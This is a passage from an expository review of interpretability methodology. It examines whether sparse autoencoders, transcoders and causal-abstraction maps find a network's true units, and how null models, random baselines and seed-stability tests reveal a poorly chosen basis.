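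A transistor that is stuck on also sends a wrong signal, in addition to failing to do its job, so some of the 1,560 general failures may be what Li and Janson call spoofing. A gentler lesion might change the counts, but it would still target one transistor at a time.

The study is strong evidence that complete and repeatable data do not by themselves reveal the right units. It doesn't rule out finding those units from the data. Jonas and Kording write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

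### More features than neurons

In the example with *a* and *b*, a rotation was enough because there were two signals and two neurons. Language models seem to represent many more features (properties of the text) than they have neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it a poor unit of description. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles.

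Three features, for example, can share two neurons if their directions point 120° apart:

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−½, √3/2) and *d*₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, so a later layer that replaces negative results with zero recovers the features exactly. If the first two features are both present, the activations are (½, √3/2) and the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the later layer detects the right features at half their strength. The arrangement works well only if features rarely occur together. No rotation can separate all three features, because a rotation of two neurons gives only two axes.

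A sparse autoencoder deals with this by proposing a dictionary with more directions than the activations have dimensions. In linear algebra such a dictionary is not strictly a basis, but it has the same purpose here. An encoder turns the activations *x* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, most of which are zero. The features' directions, weighted by these strengths, add up to the reconstruction *x̂*. Training typically minimises

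‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ S*(*f*),

where *S* penalises using many features at once, and the researcher chooses *λ* and the size of the dictionary. Neither term measures whether the network computes with these features. The SAE therefore proposes units that reconstruct the activations economically, and whether they are also the network's units is a separate matter.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of the smallest GPT-2, and two SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

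To test completeness, they invented stitching, which inserts a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature has added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE probably already represented that information. For instance, if the smaller SAE already reconstructs a signal of strength 3 in the activations, a second copy could raise the reconstruction to 6. In that case, they swap the corresponding features instead of adding one.

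Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase for the larger SAE. Error kept falling up to the largest GPT-2 SAE, so even the second-largest was probably incomplete.

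Larger dictionaries have a different problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary of nine can have a feature for each combination, such as "blue square", so it needs only one per object. The penalty on active features favours the nine combinations, even if the network stores colour and shape separately.

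To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and described each original direction with about four of them. It divided a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system had parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. As a check, a language model was given only descriptions of a feature's parts and had to pick the original feature from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

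These results are good evidence against a canonical dictionary, because small dictionaries miss features and large ones contain features with recognisable parts. The results do not establish that those parts are the true units. The meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variation in the directions, and it too favours sparse descriptions. A network could also use "Einstein" as a single unit in later computation even if the direction resembles a sum of others. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

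### The right output from another computation

SAEs describe what activations contain, but some newer tools also replace the computation between activations. One of these is the transcoder, a sparse network that reads a layer's input and predicts its output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, writes that the field underestimated how large a change it was to replace the computation. An awkward basis for the activations may make a computation hard to follow, but a transcoder can produce the right output through a different computation from the one the layer performs.

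Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. It can do so with two neurons per input:

|*x*ᵢ| = max(0, *x*ᵢ) + max(0, −*x*ᵢ).

With varied training data, the transcoder learns this solution. Olah then repeated one input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the data. When *p* made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that detected *p* and produced the right answer for it directly. The real layer has no special mechanism for *p*. The transcoder learned one because its training penalises active features, and handling *p* with one feature incurs a smaller penalty than using three.

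The difference between the transcoder and the real layer shows up when the input changes slightly. Using only the first three inputs, suppose the additional feature has strength max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) and adds that amount to each of the three outputs. On (1, 1, 1), its strength is 1 and the output is (1, 1, 1), the same as the real layer's. If the third input falls to 0.5, the real layer gives (1, 1, 0.5). The feature's strength falls to 0.5, so if no other feature responds, the transcoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting one output from the other on the original input would have given a distortion of exactly zero.

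Olah's proposed remedy compares how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. These responses form a matrix called the Jacobian. For the first three inputs and outputs at *p*, the two matrices in this example are:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real layer, change in input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Real layer, change in input 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Real layer, change in input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
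| Transcoder, change in any one input | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Computing the whole matrix for a large layer would take a lot of computation. Olah instead penalises the difference between the two layers' responses to small random changes, which gives the same result on average. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, though some of the remaining features were slightly off. A transcoder could still learn to imitate the responses with features that are barely active. Olah also expects superposition to blur the real layer's Jacobian, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

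Olah presents this as preliminary, and a toy model can't show how often the problem occurs in language models. A single-layer transcoder is also limited in how far it can diverge, because it has to match the real output after every layer. Cross-layer transcoders can diverge further because their features can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines them in a small logical network whose mechanism is known. The transcoders could replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of single steps and still match the network's behaviour. For example, a real network might first check whether *A* and *B* are true and then combine the result with *C*. A replacement that detects all three at once gives the same answer but omits the intermediate step the researcher wanted to find.

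### Many explanations that pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation would survive an almost exhaustive search, using networks small enough to make that search possible. Their first network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, *A* and *B*, is 1. XOR can be written as "*A* or *B*, but not both", or as "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*". These algorithms have different intermediate results, so it makes sense to ask which one a network uses.

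The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then assigned a logical operation to each neuron in a circuit, requiring only that the assignments fit the activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate results. They tested each possible mapping with interventions, as in DAS, and found 159 with perfect accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so they could not tell from the interventions which algorithm the network used.

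When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

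The totals probably overstate the number of distinct explanations, because circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model has far more possible inputs, but it also has far more places where an algorithm might fit. Méloux and colleagues do not claim that the numbers carry over to larger models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish there should show why. That seems reasonable given how quickly the numbers grew.

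Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, reached a more general result by allowing any reversible change of coordinates within a layer, however complicated. Rotations are a very restricted case. They proved that, with this freedom, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
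- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because an unlimited map can compute the algorithm itself. The activations identify the input, so the map can assign each of the algorithm's variables the value it should have. After an intervention, the map can produce activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires, because the third condition guarantees that such activations exist. Every intervention therefore succeeds, whatever the network was doing.

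The second and third conditions are the most doubtful. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for newly initialised transformers, the type of network behind language models. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory.

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could find such a map, so the researchers also trained some. On the task of naming the person who receives an object, flexible nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained Pythia models with random weights. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model.

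Using more flexible maps also removed information about location. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs of objects, rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in the first two, while nonlinear maps worked almost equally well in all three. From the rotation results, a researcher might conclude that the third layer no longer contains the intermediate results in a usable form. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

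### Restricting the maps, or testing their predictions

One reply is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when a researcher has good reason to think the network stores a variable along straight directions. This excludes most of the maps that carry out the algorithm themselves. It also fits their finding that the success of linear maps rose with the network's ability, though they say they cannot formalize this intuition.

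But restricting the maps to linear ones assumes something about how networks store information, which is part of what the research is trying to find out. Small recurrent networks can store sequences in a form that no linear map separates. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in a trained language model where a variable that affects behaviour needs a nonlinear map, but they expect that researchers will have to deal with more complex shapes, such as the loop that represents weekdays in Llama.

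Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* reports that a rotation combined with a further linear map can make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. But on tasks that need more flexibility, rotations alone failed to find meaningful representations. Stricter limits on the allowed maps therefore reduce false discoveries but miss more real ones.

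The other reply is to judge a basis by what it helps researchers predict or control. Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter's theorem and connect it with an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under loose enough definitions, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues grant that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs or after further training.

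Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of objects are alike in the way described earlier. If the child does this by checking each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work when one pair is arrows instead of faces. If the child fails with arrows, that explanation is wrong or too broad. An explanation that only records the answers to the original pictures makes no prediction about arrows.

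This standard rules out at least some of the trivial maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on unfamiliar versions of a task. Accuracy on new inputs is therefore a better test of a basis than higher accuracy on familiar ones, though two bases may predict equally well on every input tried so far.

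Méloux and colleagues point out that a single explanation may not be necessary. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that make the same predictions with different basic quantities. Some of the variety in explanations comes from describing a network at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* argues that researchers have to accept this variety if they want to compare networks, because one algorithm can have many implementations. Accepting it is reasonable for someone who only needs predictions, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a model reached an answer for a particular reason, since two explanations may predict the same answer but give different reasons for it.

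### The unit as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues conclude from the history of neuroscience that researchers should treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. A method that looks for selective neurons will often find some, but finding them does not show that the computation takes place in single neurons. When neuroscientists excluded the individually selective neurons from recordings of the prefrontal cortex, they could still read the task's variables from the remaining neurons. In artificial networks, a neuron's selectivity can be a poor guide to its importance. Other researchers have found single neurons that have a clear meaning and change the output as expected when manipulated, so the neuron is not always the wrong unit.

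They recommend stating precisely which behaviour needs explaining, then testing the levels next to the chosen one. After finding a selective neuron, a researcher can check whether the wider population carries the same information without it. After finding a pattern across a population, the researcher can check whether a few neurons are enough to produce the behaviour.

This is the first of five principles, which build on the earlier point that the choice of measurement is part of the evidence. The second separates information that a network contains from information that it uses, and the third separates showing that a component matters from showing what it does. The fourth concerns how components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a brain region that prepares movements and is present on both sides of the mouse brain. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its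 activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, activity did not recover before the movement was due. The two sides could restore each other, so describing either side alone would have missed part of the mechanism.

The fifth principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions and then reconsider the original unit. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a network's algorithm remained fairly stable during training while the components that carried it out changed. In such cases, the algorithm is a better unit for a general claim than any component.

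The principles are advice without new experiments, and they don't specify how many levels a researcher should test before stopping. But they can be applied to the network that stores *a* and *b*. If the first neuron really held two-thirds of *a*, zeroing it should lower the output by two-thirds whatever the value of *b*. Changing *b* from 1 to −1 halves the drop, so two more runs are enough to refute the hypothesis. The direction (1, 1)/√2 passes the same test, because removing it takes away all of *a* for both values of *b*.

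## Which controls reveal a badly chosen basis?

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis on the scans. At some points in the salmon's brain, the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had not corrected for the number of points tested. A scan contains thousands of points, and if a researcher tests 1,000 where nothing is happening and accepts every p-value below 0.05, about 50 will pass by chance.

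*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the same check for neural networks. The researcher runs the complete analysis on a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism, and sees whether the analysis still produces an explanation. One example used BERT, a language model, with random weights. Its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

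The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error. The result depends on the sample or the random seed, or the researcher has not corrected for many tests. This was the salmon's problem.
- Misspecification. Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly, as when a researcher describes the loop of weekdays with one straight direction.
- Non-identifiability. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
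- A mismatch between measurement and claim. A probe reads a concept from the activations, for example, and the researcher claims that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistics can reduce estimation error, and null models expose many mismatched claims. Neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper considers the deepest problem.

### Testing against random networks

To turn the salmon check into a statistical test, the researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* randomised versions of it. If *T* is the score on the trained network, the p-value is

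*p* = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least *T*) / (*B* + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. The 1 added to both counts is the trained network itself, which would be one more random network if the null hypothesis were true. With *B* random networks, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100.

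Twenty random networks are enough for a single test at the usual threshold of 0.05, but not for many tests. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers with a strict correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004, which takes at least 239 random networks. Testing each feature in a dictionary of 16,384 separately would take more than 327,000. Comparing one summary, such as the highest score of any feature, with the same summary in each random network takes fewer networks because it is a single test.

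*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests on probes, each with 100 random networks. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those of probes on the random networks. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can probably learn which words occur in positive reviews. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on trained BERT than on the random networks only in the middle layers.

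The third test used probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The null kept the trained embeddings, the vectors with which each word enters the network, and randomised only the layers after them. Probes explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. Probes on the trained network's final layers exceeded the null by about 25 standard deviations. The trained layers add geographical information, but comparing their results only with guessing would have overstated how much, because the embeddings already contained some of it.

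If a probe fails to beat the null, its accuracy is not evidence that the layers learned to compute the information, though the network may still contain it.

### What each null rules out

Each null keeps some properties of the network and destroys others, so the choice depends on the claim.

| Null | What stays the same | What the researcher cannot claim if the result survives |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights everywhere | Architecture and input text | Training produced the result |
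| Random layers, trained embeddings | The learned word vectors as well | The layers computed the result |
| One randomised block | What the other blocks learned | This block produced the result |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances, angles and everything a linear probe can read | Single neurons are special |
| Shuffled labels | Activations and number of examples | The result depends on the labels |
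| Control task | Activations and type of probe | The network did the work, not the probe |
| Partly trained network | Architecture and early learning | The result explains an ability that appeared later |

Shuffled labels and control tasks are easy to confuse. If a researcher shuffles the labels at random, a probe has nothing to learn, so its accuracy on new examples should fall to chance. In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it. "Table" might always belong to class 7, for example, so a probe can succeed even on new sentences by memorising the words. If a probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on the control task, the probe's capacity to memorise could explain most of its success. That explanation is much less likely if its control score is only 30%.

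Sutter and colleagues had already used partly trained networks as a null for their flexible maps.

Random rotations test the choice of basis most directly. Suppose the two signals in the earlier two-neuron network, *a* and *b*, vary independently and by the same amount. The researcher scores a basis by the highest correlation between *a* and either direction in the basis. Both neurons lie at 45° to the direction that carries *a*, so the neuron basis scores cos 45°, or about 0.71. Zero is the wrong baseline for this score, because every rotated basis has a direction within 45° of the one that carries *a*. The neuron basis therefore has the lowest possible score, while random rotations average about 0.90.

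The right basis scores 1, but with only two neurons it would not clearly beat the null, because about 18% of random rotations score above 0.99. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, a random basis almost never comes that close to the right one. A linear probe that reads both neurons would not reveal a badly chosen basis, because it recovers *a* perfectly after every rotation.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

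In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-weight null to SAEs, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the finished model and on three random versions: the model before any training, a version with every weight matrix redrawn at random with the same mean and variance, and one that kept only the trained embeddings. They also fed the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so no word had a consistent representation.

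Heap and colleagues then measured automated interpretability on a sample of 100 features per SAE. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge which marked words in other examples would activate it. In the larger models, features from trained and random networks received similar scores, while the control stayed near chance, which confirms that the score can fail. In the smallest models, features from random networks scored lower than those from trained networks.

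Features from the random networks were easy to describe because they were simple. Many responded to a single word, such as "papers" or "trainers". Heap and colleagues measured this simplicity with entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, where features responded to more varied wording. In the random networks it generally stayed lower. Unlike features of the random networks, some trained-network features had high entropy and still matched their descriptions well.

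Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of score distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones, and another study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) followed up on this result with Pythia-1B in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. They trained one set of SAEs on the finished model and another on the model before its training. The automated descriptions again separated the two sets only slightly, but the gap was much larger on most tests that use concepts labelled by people. One of these, sparse probing, looks for the single feature that best identifies a concept, such as a profession or a language, and tests it on new text.

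Another supervised test starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, so its predictions don't separate profession from gender. The researcher sets to zero the SAE features most related to gender and measures how far the classifier's accuracy on professions recovers. If accuracy is 60% before the ablation and 75% after it, and a classifier trained without the bias reaches 90%, the score is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. SAEs from the trained network did considerably better on this test too.

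Part of the gap comes from the networks rather than the SAEs. A probe with access to all the activations reached 94% accuracy on the trained network and 84% on the random one, so the random network's SAEs had less information to find. The random network scored higher on one test, which ablates the features for one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes are unaffected. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing this test's scores across networks, because the random network's classifiers started from lower accuracy. It is fairer to compare each SAE with its own network's raw activations. The random network's SAEs did about as well as its raw activations or worse.

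### Randomising the dictionary instead

A researcher can also randomise parts of the SAE and leave the network unchanged. An SAE's encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and its decoder holds each feature's direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three restricted versions. The first had a decoder frozen at random directions. In the second, training could move each decoder direction only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third had a frozen random encoder and learned only the thresholds and the decoder.

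The table shows results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. The editing test checks whether an edit can change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language its people speak.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Editing |
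|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The nearly frozen decoder also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Its directions almost certainly aren't the network's own, because in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of its 73,728 random starting directions lies close enough to a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The editing test also had room to show a difference, since Karvonen and colleagues report 0.87 for a supervised method that trains its own rotation. High editing and interpretability scores are therefore weak evidence that the decoder directions form the right basis.

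The claim that these baselines match trained SAEs needs qualification. Korznikov and colleagues' headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline did equally well on all of them. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in 41 of 60 on probing and editing. The baselines are also only partly random. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn to detect when a concept is present, which sparse probing measures. Freezing the encoder instead lowered the probing score to 0.64, about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues obtained from the raw activations at this layer.

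Korznikov and colleagues suggest that sparse probing scores are high partly because some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. Luck in a small sample can't be the main reason, since the test uses new examples. More likely, some random directions really correlate with the concept. Shuffling the labels would detect sampling luck but not these correlations, so a random dictionary is a useful additional null.

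Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict on SAEs. If a new type of SAE clearly beat all three baselines, that would be better evidence that it had learned meaningful features.

### Do features come back with another seed?

An SAE's random starting weights are as arbitrary as a tag's position on a protein, and a researcher can change them by retraining with another seed.

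In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as repeated in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions almost never match this closely, so the repeated features must come from training and its data.

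Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, instead paired the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and reported the average similarity. For the most consistent type of SAE on Pythia-160M, the average was about 0.80 overall, 0.51 for rare features and 0.96 for the most frequent ones. These figures are probably near the upper end of what current methods achieve, because they selected the training settings that gave the most consistent results. They cite earlier work in which the overlap between standard SAEs was sometimes as low as 30%.

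A stricter measure also uses the encoder. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), two features count as shared only if the encoder and decoder pairings agree and both similarities exceed 0.7. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) also matched both parts in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, comparing SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma 2 2B's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features had a strict match in the larger run when training used 5 million tokens, and 29% did with 50 million. Yet at 5 million tokens, reconstruction and several other scores were already close to those of the larger run, so the scores levelled off while the features were still changing.

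### When subspaces repeat but features do not

Two runs can find the same region of activation space and divide it differently. Suppose one SAE has three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another has

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

These directions are also at right angles to one another. The highest similarity between any feature in the first set and any in the second is 2/3, just below the threshold of 0.7, so no feature counts as repeated. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so they can describe the same activations.

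Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. Features that rarely repeated across runs spanned about 59–65% of the full number of effective dimensions, compared with 80–81% for stable features. The main directions of one run's unstable features also fitted the unstable features of other runs well. In artificial data where some true features lay in a small subspace, SAEs recovered that subspace across seeds but not the individual features.

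These subspaces are large, so some overlap is expected by chance. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector, so the overlap should be compared with that figure, not zero. Still, the results suggest that researchers can sometimes make a reliable claim about a group of features even when they can't make one about any single feature.

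The unstable features were also less important on average. They were active about 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.44% for stable features. They also responded more often to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable ones still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. These are averages, so instability alone isn't a good reason to discard a feature.

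### Other dictionaries and unlike methods

Changing an SAE's size, as Leask and colleagues did, tests more than changing its seed, which leaves the design in place. Karvonen and colleagues found that the best size depends on the test. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, reconstruction and automated descriptions generally improved, but most types of SAE became worse at isolating a concept in a few features. The main exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns features at several levels of detail at the same time.

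A method that doesn't use an SAE can reveal errors that many SAEs share, such as feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Both apply to "snake", but the penalty on active features is lower if the general one is off. The "starts with S" feature may then respond to 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%.

Karvonen and colleagues detect this by training an ordinary classifier to recognise first letters from the activations. If the classifier recognises the S in "snake" but the SAE's main S feature doesn't account for it, they look for other features that do. The classifier is a useful independent check because it is trained without a sparsity penalty. But it shares the usual weakness of probes, and it works only for concepts the researcher can label in advance.

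### Data whose features are known

Researchers can test an SAE directly by constructing the features themselves, as Liu and Chen did when they planted pathways to test their detectors. Korznikov and colleagues created 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

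They then made some features much more common than others, as in real text. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct well while missing most of the true features.

The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions also stayed competitive. The experiment shows that some current types of SAE can fail even when the data fit their assumptions, but we can't use it to estimate what share of a language model's features an SAE recovers.

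Song and colleagues used known features to test whether agreement between runs is a good substitute for similarity to the true features. In a small example with the correct dictionary size, both measures rose together during training and ended at similar values. With 160 dictionary features for 80 true ones, the average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was 0.77, because the dictionary had room for several near-copies of each true feature and different runs learned different copies. Low agreement can therefore make a dictionary look worse than it is.

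### Why agreement is not enough

High agreement can also mislead, because methods may share a bias, as when antibody staining agreed with the false MreB helices. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, all four types of SAE were biased towards frequent features. Two such SAEs could agree closely on the common features while both missed most of the rare ones. Training with more seeds, or even other types of SAE, would not reveal the missing features.

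The sparsity penalty can cause a more serious shared error. In the earlier example with three colours and three shapes, the SAE might learn the same nine combinations from every seed. If the network stored colour and shape separately, that basis would be wrong despite the perfect agreement. Varying the penalty or comparing the SAE with separate classifiers for colour and shape would be a better test than retraining it with another seed.

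Proofs that SAEs will agree do not solve this problem. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it will find the same features as one trained on all of it. But they assume that training reaches the best solution and that only one set of features achieves it. Song and colleagues prove that the set of features is unique under other conditions, including exact sparsity and perfect reconstruction, which SAEs on language models do not meet. Even if the SAEs met these conditions, the only set of features that satisfied the training objective might not be the one the network computes with.

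Passing a null test doesn't make an explanation unique, because the test compares it with randomness, not with other explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing either unit alone reproduces the output for both inputs, so both circuits could easily outperform randomised networks. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size and exchanging *A* and *B* leaves the network unchanged.

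Interventions can distinguish between these explanations. If the input is 1 and the researcher sets *A* to 0, the network still outputs 1 because of *B*, but the circuit with only *A* predicts 0. Setting *B* to 0 rules out the circuit with only *B* in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that includes both units. In a larger network, backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, and the researcher doesn't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the remaining explanations.
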